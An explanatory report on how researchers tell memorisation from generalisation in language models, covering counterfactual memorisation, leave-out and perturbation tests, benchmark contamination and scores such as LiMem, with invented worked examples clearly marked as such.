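# Counterfactual memorisation in language models: when success depends on familiar wording

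## What is the difference between memorising and generalising in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer a question correctly for two different reasons. It may have learned a method that works for questions of that kind, which researchers call generalisation. Or it may have remembered the answer because its training included the same question or one much like it, which researchers call memorisation. Both can produce the same correct answer as long as the question stays the same, so researchers have had to devise tests to tell them apart.

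### Learning to predict the next token

A language model learns from text called its training data. For the leading models, this text comes from all over the internet, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts its size at billions or trillions of examples. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pre-training, the first stage, the model receives the opening of a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure then checks which token came next and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, of which a large model has billions) so that the model would give that token a slightly higher probability. After enough rounds of this next-token prediction, the model can write, translate and do sums, although nobody programmed it to.

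Training measures only the model's prediction, not how the model reached it. Suppose the training data contain the line "12 + 7 = 19". The model can get better at predicting the last token by getting better at addition or by storing this line, and its error shrinks either way. The same ambiguity arises in fine-tuning, when developers train the model further on a smaller, more selective set of texts, such as questions paired with good answers.

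A language model cannot store all of its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. From experiments on much smaller models, they estimate that one parameter can hold about 3.6 bits, less than half of what a computer usually uses to store a single letter. Most of what such a model does must therefore rest on regularities in the text. But it still has plenty of room for particular passages, especially those that appear often. A test of 5,000 mathematics problems takes up perhaps a few megabytes, so the model could have stored all of it.

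*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes generalisation as the ability to find underlying patterns in the training data and use them to produce something new. Morris and colleagues distinguish generalisation from memorisation by the kind of information a model holds. A model generalises to the extent that it holds information about the process that generated the data, and memorises to the extent that it holds information about the particular dataset it was trained on. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) surveyed the field in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* and concluded that memorisation has no universally accepted definition.

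Memorisation is not always a fault. A model cannot work out the capital of Mongolia by reasoning, so it has to have stored it, and Satvaty and colleagues count retained facts of this kind as desirable. Memorisation becomes a problem when a task is meant to require a skill and the model uses a stored answer instead.

### Benchmarks and contamination

That can easily happen on a benchmark, a standardised set of tasks that developers use to compare models. Many benchmarks are public, and training data come from the internet, so test questions or close copies of them can end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination.

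Test questions can enter training data unintentionally. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens, through the benchmark's own files, which web crawlers collect; blog posts, teaching materials and write-ups that discuss the questions; and fine-tuning sets that contain similar questions and answers. It also lists developers who add test questions on purpose to raise their leaderboard ranking. Filters that look for exact matches miss paraphrases and may miss near-duplicates, which differ from the original in only a few words. Outsiders usually cannot check for contamination, since most developers either do not track it or do not disclose it, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

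An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of how much contamination can do for a score. The researchers fine-tuned one model, with 7 billion parameters, in three ways and tested each version on the same six benchmarks:

| Fine-tuning data | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% |
| About 13,700 examples, including three full copies of all six benchmarks | 53.3% |
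| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% |

The leaked questions raised scores by nearly 11 points, and extensive practice without them raised scores by nearly 19. On one of the six tests, a set of mathematics problems, the model that had seen the leaked questions scored higher than the one that had practised (44.5% against 37.5%). Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which model had practised and which had seen the questions in advance.

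This matters because people use test scores to predict how a model will do on new cases, and some important decisions depend on that prediction. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that it uses benchmark results in deciding whether a model is safe to release. In February 2026 it stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a leading benchmark of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons. In one task, the hidden checks required a setting named "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting anyway, along with the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that rising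 scores on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

The other reason was that many of the tasks had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. A score can therefore be a poor guide to ability for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

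How much contamination matters also depends on what the scores are used for. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), an audit of 47 publicly released models, found that contamination raised their scores by broadly similar amounts and seldom changed their order. The ranking can therefore still help a buyer choose between two models, but a hospital or bank that wants to know whether the better one is good enough needs an accurate score.

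### One word problem and its copy

An invented example shows why a right answer cannot settle the matter. Imagine that the following problem has been going round textbooks and homework sites for years:

> A train leaves the station with 84 passengers. At the first stop half of them get off and 15 people get on. How many passengers are on the train now?

Half of 84 is 42, and 15 more makes 57. Two models could both give this answer but reach it differently. One has learned that "half of them get off" means halving the number, whatever it is, and works the problem out. The other has seen this text so often in training that the opening words are enough to make "57" by far the most probable answer. Asking again won't show which model memorised the answer. Asking for the working may not either, because homework sites print the working too, and the second model can reproduce it.

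Morris and colleagues make the same point with a harder calculation. Suppose the training data contain the question "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" and its 31-digit answer, and the model later gives all 31 digits correctly. It may have stored the digits, but people expect a language model to do simple mathematics, and it could have calculated them.

If one number is changed so that the train leaves with 96 passengers, the first model answers 63. The second may well still answer 57, or give some other wrong number. The new question is no harder than the original, because halving 96 takes the same skill as halving 84.

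A real model can both memorise and generalise. For example, it might have a method that works seven times out of ten, but solve one particular problem almost every time because the text is familiar. It would then do worse on an altered copy of that problem than on the original, even though it can do more than recall answers. If the version with 96 passengers has also appeared on homework sites, the model may have memorised that too, so a correct answer of 63 is weaker evidence of generalising than it seems.

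Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, deliberately built something close to the second model. They trained small language models from scratch on web text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. Up to about ten copies made little difference, but at around a hundred, scores rose sharply to the ceiling. The researchers then altered the problems in two ways. One version reworded each problem but kept its numbers, a meaning-preserving change that leaves the correct answer the same. The other kept the wording but changed the numbers, an answer-changing edit that makes the old answer wrong. In both cases, scores dropped to practically zero, the level of models trained without the benchmark.

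The result is easy to interpret, partly because the models were so small. The largest had 344 million parameters, and without the leaked copies the models could solve almost none of the problems, so they could succeed only by memorising the solutions. A large current model can do a good deal of mathematics, so it could either recall a memorised solution or work one out. People mostly want to know about models of this kind.

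### Two "what if" questions

The train problem raises two counterfactual questions, which are questions about what would happen if something were different. The first is how the model would answer this same problem if it had never seen it in training. The second is how the model, with its training unchanged, would answer a slightly different problem. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to ask whether the model can "really" do the problem.

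*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021; formally published in 2023) introduced the term counterfactual memorisation for the difference in a model's expected performance on an example between training runs that include the example and runs that do not. Any measurement that compares models trained with and without a given example is a leave-out test. Zhang and colleagues used a distinction from psychology to separate two kinds of memory that earlier work had treated as one. Semantic memory holds general knowledge such as grammar and common facts, while episodic memory holds the specific contents of single events. They would like models to have semantic memory without episodic memory. Their experiments used ordinary documents, not word problems, and measured performance as the share of next tokens that a model predicted correctly.

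The second question is whether a model depends on familiar wording, meaning that it answers a familiar question correctly but fails when the form or details change, even though the new version requires no more skill. Researchers look for this with a perturbation test, which compares a model's answers to a familiar question and a slightly changed version. "Memorisation" also has a third sense, verbatim extraction, which means getting a model to output a passage of its training data word for word.

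Counterfactual memorisation of an example can be low even when a model's success on it depends on familiar wording, and high when it doesn't. The train problem illustrates the first case. Suppose the training data contain 300 near-duplicates of it. In a leave-out test that removes one copy and retrains, the new model will still answer 57 because 299 remain, so counterfactual memorisation of that copy is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues intended this, since their measure is meant to identify text that a model could have learned from only one source and to exclude common text. Yet the same model may answer incorrectly in a perturbation test that changes the problem so that the train leaves with 96 passengers, which would suggest that its success depends almost wholly on the familiar text.

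Now suppose instead that the problem appears once, and that it is the only text in the training data from which the model could have learned how to deal with passengers getting on and off. A model solves the problem only if it was trained on this text, so counterfactual memorisation is high. But the model may have learned the method from it, in which case it will also get 63 for the changed version. The word "memorisation" in the measure's name can make this look like a fault, even though the model has learned what a worked example is meant to teach.

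Anyone who can put questions to a finished model, such as a commercial chatbot, can run a perturbation test, but a leave-out test requires control over the training and the means to train again without the example. Training the largest models takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, so almost no one but their developers can run a leave-out test on them.

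## How is memorisation measured by leaving an example out of training?

A leave-out test compares models trained with a given example to models trained without it. Researchers first developed this comparison for classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into categories. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a score for how far a training procedure memorises the label of one example. The score is the probability that a model gives the example its recorded label after training on the whole dataset, minus the same probability after training without that example. Feldman used the score to argue that memorising can be necessary for good accuracy.

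*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the score with a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A model trained on the picture can learn to answer "chair", while a model trained without it would answer "cat", so the score is close to 1. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat picture, the score is close to 0, because a model can learn the right answer from the other cat pictures in the dataset.

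### The definition for language models

Documents don't come with labels, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the probability of a correct label with a measure of how well a model predicts the text. They also compared models trained on random parts of the dataset, which makes the score much cheaper to estimate. Their definition of counterfactual memorisation is:

> mem(x) = E<sub>S ∋ x</sub>[ M(A(S), x) ] − E<sub>S ∌ x</sub>[ M(A(S), x) ]

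- **x** is one training example, which in their experiments is a whole document such as a news article.
- **S** is a random subset of the full training dataset, D. The first term covers subsets that contain x (S ∋ x), and the second covers subsets that do not (S ∌ x).
- **A** is the training algorithm, and A(S) is the model it produces from the subset S.
- **M(A(S), x)** is that model's performance on x. Zhang and colleagues used per-token accuracy. They gave the model the true text up to each point, took its most probable next token, and counted the share of tokens it got right.
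- **E** is the expected value, the average over the random choice of subset and over the chance elements in training, such as the parameters' starting values.

A score of 0.40 means that models trained on a document predict its tokens with an accuracy 40 percentage points higher than models that were not trained on it. A score near zero may mean that models predict the document well without having seen it, or that they predict it badly even after training on it.

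### One set of models for every example

The most obvious way to estimate such a score is to train a model on everything, remove one document, train again and compare. The experimenter would have to repeat both runs many times to see the document's effect, because two training runs on identical data already produce slightly different models, and removing one document among millions usually makes less difference than that. The whole process would then have to be repeated for every other document. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated that getting the typical error of each score below 0.1 for a collection of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs.

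Their solution was to leave out many examples at once, at random. Chiyuan Zhang, a co-author of both papers, later used the same procedure for language models:

1. Draw m random subsets of the dataset, all of the same size.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. Measure every model's performance on example x.
4. Sort the models into those whose subset contained x (the IN models) and those whose subset did not (the OUT models).
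5. Subtract the OUT models' average performance from the IN models' average.

Measuring another example requires repeating only the last three steps, which involve no training. The table shows invented results for six models, each trained on a random half of a collection that includes a news report and a templated notice about share options.

| Model | News report in training? | Accuracy on news report | Notice in training? | Accuracy on notice |
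| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 0.80 | No | 0.90 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.76 | Yes | 0.92 |
| 3 | No | 0.42 | Yes | 0.94 |
| 4 | No | 0.38 | No | 0.88 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.84 | No | 0.92 |
| 6 | No | 0.40 | Yes | 0.93 |

For the news report, the IN models (1, 2 and 5) average 0.80 and the OUT models (3, 4 and 6) average 0.40, so the score is 0.40. For the notice, the IN models (2, 3 and 6) average 0.93 and the OUT models (1, 4 and 5) average 0.90, so the score is 0.03. The same six training runs could provide a score for every other document in the collection, because each document has its own split of IN and OUT models.

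The IN and OUT models for the news report also differ in thousands of other documents. Because the documents were assigned at random, these differences tend to cancel out, although six models would be far too few in practice. Feldman and Zhang proved that the number of runs needed for a given precision doesn't grow with the number of examples. A typical error of σ requires on the order of 1/σ<sup>2</sup> runs in total, whereas the one-at-a-time method needs that many for each example.

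Training each model on only part of the data saves computation but changes what the score measures. A subset contains fewer documents similar to a given one than the full dataset does, so the document's score will tend to be higher. Larger subsets reduce this problem but leave fewer OUT models for each example. Feldman and Zhang used subsets of 70% and trained between 2,000 and 4,000 image classifiers for each dataset.

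### Which documents score high

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to three collections of English text: news articles (RealNews), general web pages (C4) and Wikipedia. From each they took 2<sup>21</sup> (about 2.1 million) documents and trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters. Every model trained on a random 25% of the documents for 60 epochs, or full passes. A typical document therefore had about 100 IN models and 300 OUT models.

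Using 400 models was enough for a stable ranking of the documents. Separate groups of 96 models produced similar rankings, and rankings from 192 models correlated at 0.992 or higher with the ranking from all 400.

On RealNews, the models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their own training documents and 31.1% in documents they had never seen. The average score across documents should be roughly the difference between these figures, because the IN models' average is accuracy on training text and the OUT models' average is accuracy on unseen text. That comes to about 0.16 or 0.17 in all three collections. Individual documents lay far above and below it:

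| Document in RealNews | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Press release from the American Jewish Congress, all in capitals | 0.65 |
| Acknowledgement of traditional landowners, in English and Arabic | 0.58 |
| Recipe for pork soup with wonton noodles | 0.58 |
| News report about a suspended school student in Texas | 0.28 |
| Notice of new share options in Digital Realty Trust | 0.04 |
| Almost the same notice for Abercrombie & Fitch | 0.04 |

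The highest-scoring texts were mostly unusual in form, such as those with capitals, lists, tables or a mixture of languages. Reports of particular events came next. The two share notices follow one template and differ in little more than the company, dates and prices, so a model that has never seen one of them can learn nearly all of it from similar notices. Websites showed the same pattern. The United Nations Digital Library, which has many multilingual documents, scored high, while a site that generates a similar page for every American postcode scored very low.

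Memorisation scores peaked for documents of intermediate difficulty. Zhang and colleagues measured how easy a document was by adding its IN and OUT accuracies. The easiest documents had low scores because the OUT models could already predict them, and the hardest had low scores because even the IN models failed to learn them. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since two accuracies that are both near 1 or both near 0 can't differ by much. But because the hardest documents also score low, a low score doesn't mean that a model handles a text well.

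Memorisation also grew with training. In RealNews, the scores of 59% of documents rose at every stage the researchers checked, and no document's score fell by a meaningful amount. At some stage, 99.5% of documents scored above 0.1, but only 15% scored above 0.2.

Some of this growth may come from the OUT models getting worse. From about the fifth epoch the models began to overfit, so they kept improving on their training documents while their accuracy on unseen ones fell. That fall raises the score even if the IN models have stopped improving. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure that avoids this problem, called contextual memorisation. It compares a model trained on a text with the best result that a model trained without it reaches at any epoch. The paper proves that this score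 is never higher than the counterfactual one and never starts to rise earlier. By this standard, the scores after 60 epochs probably overstate how much the models gained from each document.

### Repetition lowers the score

Zhang and colleagues checked whether repeated texts count as less memorised in real data by searching RealNews for near-duplicates. About 38,000 of some 2 million documents had at least one. Within this group, documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorisation scores (correlation −0.39).

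The effect is gradual because each model trains on a random subset of the collection. If that subset is a quarter of the collection and a document has one near-duplicate, about 75% of the OUT models will not have trained on the near-duplicate either. With ten near-duplicates, only about 6% of the OUT models will have trained on none of them. When a text has 299 other copies, like the train problem with 84 passengers, the average OUT model has trained on about 75 of them and predicts the text almost as well as an IN model.

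A correlation of −0.39 is moderate, and it applies to less than 2% of the documents. The search found no near-duplicates for the rest, so the correlation cannot explain why some of them score higher than others. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of C4 from which a near-duplicate filter had removed about 3% of the documents, the distribution of scores hardly changed. Many templated pages remained after filtering, and the documents with the highest scores had few copies to begin with.

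A text can also score low because it follows common patterns, even if every copy of it is removed from training. Ghosh and colleagues showed this with an artificial language whose grammar they had written. For each of three strings that the grammar produces with different frequencies, they compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the string with one trained on no copies of it. By a simple test of how well the model reproduced a string, it memorised the most frequent one first, after 6 epochs, and the least frequent last, after 12. The counterfactual measure reversed this order because frequent strings share more of their rules with other strings, so the model could learn to predict them without seeing them.

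Zhang and colleagues designed the measure to discount common text, which makes it a poor test for contamination. Unless a researcher leaves out all copies of a benchmark question together, the measure can miss questions that appear hundreds of times in the training data, which are the ones a model is most likely to have memorised.

### The influence of one text on another

The same models can show how a training document affects performance on a different text. Zhang and colleagues, following Feldman and Zhang, define the counterfactual influence of a training example x on another text x′ as:

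> infl(x ⇒ x′) = E<sub>S ∋ x</sub>[ M(A(S), x′) ] − E<sub>S ∌ x</sub>[ M(A(S), x′) ]

The only change from the first formula is that the researcher tests the models on x′, while still sorting them by whether they trained on x. If x′ is x, the two formulas are identical, so counterfactual memorisation is an example's influence on itself.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each training document influenced documents they had kept out of training. For most of these, no single training document made a noticeable difference. The strongest influence they report, 0.378, was between two copies of a Reuters article whose web addresses differed only in starting with "http" or "https". The training copy's memorisation score was also 0.378, so training on it helped the model as much with the other copy as with the training copy itself. Two websites' versions of a report on a book by the former Pope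 Benedict XVI came next, at 0.12. The influence between two separately written reports of a turkey recall was only 0.04, although the training report had a memorisation score of 0.21.

A document usually needed a high memorisation score to have a strong influence on another document, but a high score didn't guarantee one. Above a score of about 0.4, the strongest influences became weaker again. Many documents in that range were poor-quality text that a model could learn only by storing it, and they contained little that helped predict anything else.

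If the train problem from the previous section is the only text from which a model could have learned to handle passengers getting on and off, the problem's memorisation score will be high whether the model learned the method or only the answer. To find out which, a researcher could measure the problem's influence on the version with 96 passengers. An IN model should do better than an OUT model on that version if it learned the method, but not if it only stored "57".

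Zhang and colleagues did not find this kind of influence. When one document strongly influenced another, the two usually shared long stretches of identical wording. They suspected that larger models would show influence between texts with similar meanings but different words, but their own models were too small to test this. Results from image classifiers offer some indirect support. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which training on one memorised photograph clearly raised accuracy on a new one. In most pairs the photographs looked alike but were not copies, so memorising one had helped the model classify a different photograph.

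### What the score describes

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that Feldman's score really measures generalisation, because it depends on whether a model can classify an example it has never seen. The objection is strong for image classifiers. They usually get nearly all of their training examples right, so the first term is close to 1 and the score is little more than the OUT models' error rate. The paper instead gives each example a random label and checks whether the model can learn it. Nothing else in the data could help predict that label, so success must come from memory.

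The objection is weaker for the language models that Zhang and colleagues trained. These models correctly predicted only 44% to 66% of the tokens in their own training documents, so the first term varied a good deal and a difficult document could still get a low score. Also, a random-label test shows that a model has stored something about an example, but not whether the model needed to store it to predict the example correctly.

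Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) also note a limit in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*: a score averaged over many training runs describes a model architecture and the way it was trained, not any one model. If the IN models average 0.80 on a document, some may have learned it almost perfectly and others hardly at all. A company that wants to know whether its new chatbot memorised a particular contract would learn only how much models like it tend to memorise that contract.

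### Cheaper estimates

The experiments on three collections took 1,200 training runs, 400 for each collection, with models far smaller than those behind current chatbots. Training a leading model 400 times for this purpose is impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate how a model that never saw the text would perform.

Shortcuts that avoid retraining the whole model can fail. Feldman and Zhang trained one image classifier on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. This was much faster but completely failed to detect memorised examples, because the earlier layers had already trained on the examples meant to be left out. Influence functions, an older statistical technique, use calculus to estimate how a model's parameters would change if one example were removed. Lesci and colleagues point out that the calculation relies on mathematical conditions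 that language models typically don't meet, which can badly bias the result.

Other shortcuts have worked to some extent for image classifiers. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses stand-ins for Feldman's score, such as a model's confidence in its answers. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) uses one saved model to calculate how well the training set covers the region around an example. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, poorly covered examples tended to have high memorisation scores. These methods rely on correlations with memorisation scores instead of comparing models, and the correlations may not hold for language models.

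#### Two models instead of hundreds

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, split a set of documents at random into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each. For any document, the model trained on it is the IN model and the other is the OUT model. They subtract the OUT model's log-probability for the document's text from the IN model's. The average of this difference over many random splits would equal counterfactual memorisation, with log-probability as the performance measure and half of the documents in each subset.

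With only one split, the estimate for a single text is noisy because it also reflects accidental differences between the two models. The method is more useful for groups of texts, where the noise averages out. Each model is also trained on only half of the data, which is a drawback when data are scarce.

One of their experiments examined when models learn a method and when they store an answer. They fine-tuned models on invented files about job applicants and asked for each applicant's "portal number", which could be worked out from details in the file using an unstated rule. To test for memorisation, they removed the file and left only the applicant's name and identification number. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few epochs and memorised almost nothing, according to a combination of measures that included the new one. When the rule was too hard, the models linked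 each portal number to the applicant's name and identification number.

#### One training run

Lesci and colleagues avoid extra training by using checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Suppose a model's performance on a batch of documents rises by 5 points between the checkpoint before it trains on them and a later one, while its performance on documents it never trains on rises by 3 points over the same period. The 3 points reflect general improvement, and the remaining 2 are the estimated effect of training on the batch. Economists call this approach difference-in-differences and use it to estimate the effects of policies.

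The estimate is right only if, without training on the batch, the model would have improved on it at the same rate as on the unseen documents. That is plausible for the average of many randomly chosen documents but not for each individual one, so the method does not score single texts. It also requires checkpoints and a record of the order in which the model saw its data, but it has the advantage of measuring memorisation in one actual model.

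Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Larger models memorised more and forgot less. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effect of many batches had faded too much for the method to detect, and the most recent batches had the strongest effects. The scores from 60 epochs on a small collection are therefore a poor guide to how much a large model retains of a document it was trained on only once, early in training.

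#### A prior in place of a second model

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, measure memorisation without OUT models. They divide a passage into an opening, p, and a continuation, s, and use the finished model to compute two probabilities. P(s | p) is the probability of the continuation after its own opening. P(s), the prior, is its average probability after 5,000 other passages drawn at random from the training data. A passage counts as memorised if P(s | p) and the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) each exceed a separate threshold.

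For example, a model given the opening "The murder was committed by" may continue with "John Doe" because it has memorised the sentence, or because "John Doe" is a common placeholder name that is fairly probable in many contexts. In the second case, the prior is high, so the ratio stays low. Among real passages, one ending in "Saginaw Bay" had a ratio of 2.9, and one ending in "Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358.

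Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against counterfactual memorisation by training small models with and without each of 50 Wikipedia passages, and found a correlation of 0.71. They then applied the ratio to two families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Of the passages that a test based on P(s | p) alone would count as memorised, between 55% and 90% had statistically common continuations. The share was still around 40% in a set of passages that each occurred only once in the training data.

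A correlation of 0.71 on 50 passages is good enough for a rough ranking, but the ratio can't be converted into a counterfactual score. Researchers have to set the threshold again for each model. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and a sample of its training data. Tiwari and colleagues have tested it only on models that had not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

The prior-aware metric is better suited to names and stock phrases than to questions that call for reasoning, such as mathematics, because the prior measures how common a continuation is but not whether it can be worked out from the opening. A competent model gives "19" a probability close to 1 after "12 + 7 =" but a very low probability after a random passage. The ratio is therefore large, and the metric can indicate memorisation even if the model did the sum. A real OUT model that had learned to add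 would also answer "19", so the counterfactual score would correctly be close to zero.

#### Planted text in larger models

Choosing the texts before training begins also saves money. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair received ordinary text. The other received the same text plus passages, biographies and benchmark questions, each inserted a random number of times, from 0 to 256. Because chance decided which items appeared, the researchers could compare planted items with similar ones that had been left out. They could also compare the model with its ordinary counterpart.

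Planting texts makes the leave-out test possible on models about 70 times larger than those of Zhang and colleagues, but it measures memorisation only of the planted texts, not of the billions of other tokens. So many planted texts might affect each other, but Wei and colleagues got matching results when they trained separate models with only one type of planted text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) placed several experiments from earlier studies in a single training run and reproduced their main findings. In its contamination experiment, four copies of a benchmark question raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

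In the *Hubble* models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on questions from three of the planted benchmarks. With 500 billion tokens, the same number of copies generally had a weaker effect. Items that appeared only in the first quarter of training had no measurable effect on the final model.

The models learned little from the planted questions beyond their answers. On most benchmarks, they did no better on left-out questions than models that had seen no planted text. The clearest case was WinoGrande, where the model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two candidates. Many of its sentences come in pairs that differ by a word or two and have opposite answers. When Wei and colleagues planted one sentence of a pair and tested the models on the other, the models were less accurate than on entirely new sentences.

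## How is memorisation measured by changing the question?

The WinoGrande experiment by Wei and colleagues was in effect a perturbation test, because it showed whether changing a familiar question changed a model's answer.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* that what counts as a sign of memorisation depends on how the question is changed. If the change preserves the meaning, as a paraphrase does, a model that works out the answer should get it right again, while a model that recalls it may fail because it no longer recognises the question. If the change alters the correct answer, a model that works out the answer should give the new one, while a model that recalls it may repeat the old one.

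They tried both changes on reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. They chose school mathematics problems that a model could solve at least once in ten attempts without writing any steps, because such quick success might come from memory. After they changed one number, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems without writing steps and to 20% when it wrote them. After they paraphrased the problems, it solved 81% without steps and 99% with them.

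Liu, Zhao and colleagues take the results on paraphrases as evidence against simple pattern matching, which seems fair. The results are weaker evidence against memorisation in general, because a model can recognise a reworded problem and still recall the stored answer. Changing a number in the problem can detect this kind of recall, which paraphrasing misses.

### Six kinds of edit

Researchers change questions in at least six ways. The table applies each to the train problem from the first section, in which a train leaves with 84 passengers, half get off, 15 people get on, and the answer is 57.

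| Edit | The train problem after the edit | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording | "Half of a train's 84 passengers leave at the first stop, where 15 others board. How many people does it now carry?" | 57 |
| New names | The train becomes the Zephyr Express | 57 |
| New setting | A shelf holds 84 books; readers borrow half of them and return 15 others | 57 |
| New numbers | The train leaves with 96 passengers | 63 |
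| Altered condition | Half of the passengers get off, and then 15 more get off | 27 |
| Removed difficulty | The train passes the first stop without stopping | 84 |

*DS-1000* (2022), a benchmark of data-science programming problems, already distinguished edits that keep the answer from edits that change it. Its "surface" edits included paraphrases, and its "semantic" edits included asking for the smallest value instead of the largest. In a trial on 20 problems, a version of OpenAI's programming model Codex still gave the original solution in 36% of cases after a semantic edit. Even swapping "largest" and "smallest" took some work, because the annotators had to find every "min", "smallest" and "minimum" in the problem, then update the surrounding code, the reference solution and the marking program.

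Moving a puzzle to a new setting removes more of the familiar text than rewording it does. *SemEval-2024 Task 9* (2024), a competition on brain-teasers, included a reworded version of each puzzle and a version set in another situation. Models had more trouble with the new situations. That is consistent with memorisation, but the model also has to apply the puzzle's trick to different material, which may be harder in itself.

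Removing the difficulty avoids this problem, because the changed question is not harder than the original. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses "unpuzzles", which are well-known puzzles without the obstacle that made them puzzling. The researchers also moved 64 unpuzzles to new settings, keeping the logical structure and the answer. If a model fails an unpuzzle but solves it in a new setting, the familiar wording is the likely cause of the failure. However, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the new versions, and the researchers kept a version only if the model that wrote it also answered it correctly. The moved puzzles may therefore look easier than they are for those two models.

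The opposite error is to make the altered question harder. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of added difficulty from the effect of changed wording. They took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and edited each one twice, changing as little text as possible and always changing the answer. The original method still worked after the "simple" edit but not after the "hard" one, which made the problem require more skill. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94% of the originals, 95% of the simple versions and 78% of the hard ones. Only a fall on the simple versions would fit this report's definition of dependence on familiar wording, and o1-mini's score did not fall on them.

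Researchers who generate puzzles by computer can control the edits more tightly. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles about islanders who are either knights, who always tell the truth, or knaves, who always lie. Their program replaces one islander's statement, or one part of it, then solves the new puzzle to check that it has exactly one solution, different from the original. Liu, Zhao and colleagues had no such guarantee, and about 10% of their edited problems kept the same answer, so some of the "old" answers they counted were correct.

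New names can also cause problems. When Xie and colleagues swapped the labels so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models they had trained on the puzzles got almost everything wrong, although the logic was identical. They suspect the models associate knights with honesty. They kept the swap for reference but based their main conclusions on gentler edits, such as unusual names or a different order of statements.

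### The LiMem score

To turn such comparisons into one number, Xie and colleagues defined the Local Inconsistency-based Memorization Score, or LiMem:

> LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

- **Acc** is the model's accuracy on the original puzzles.
- **CR**, the consistency ratio, is the share of the puzzles it solved that it still solves after the edit.

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after the edit. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its consistency ratio is 54/90, or 0.60, so LiMem is 0.90 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.36. This is the share of all the puzzles that the model solved only in their original form, 36 out of 100.

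The score includes accuracy because a model can't have memorised the answers to puzzles it gets wrong. A model that solves 4 puzzles out of 100 and loses all of them after the edit has a consistency ratio of zero, but a LiMem of only 0.04. A low score can therefore mean either that a model reasons well or that it can hardly solve the puzzles, so Xie and colleagues read it as a sign of reasoning only when accuracy is high.

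### What a model scores without memorising anything

LiMem counts every puzzle that a model solves before the edit and misses after it. A model can lose puzzles in this way simply because it is unreliable. Imagine a model that has memorised nothing and solves any puzzle, original or edited, with probability p, each attempt being independent of the others. Its accuracy is p. Of the puzzles it solved, it solves a share p again after the edit, so its consistency ratio is also p. Therefore:

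> LiMem = p × (1 − p)

This is zero if the model always succeeds or always fails. It is highest when p is 0.5, where the model gets a memorisation score of 0.25 from luck alone. At p = 0.9 it is 0.09, so the model in the worked example, which scored 0.36, lost more puzzles than this kind of unreliability would explain.

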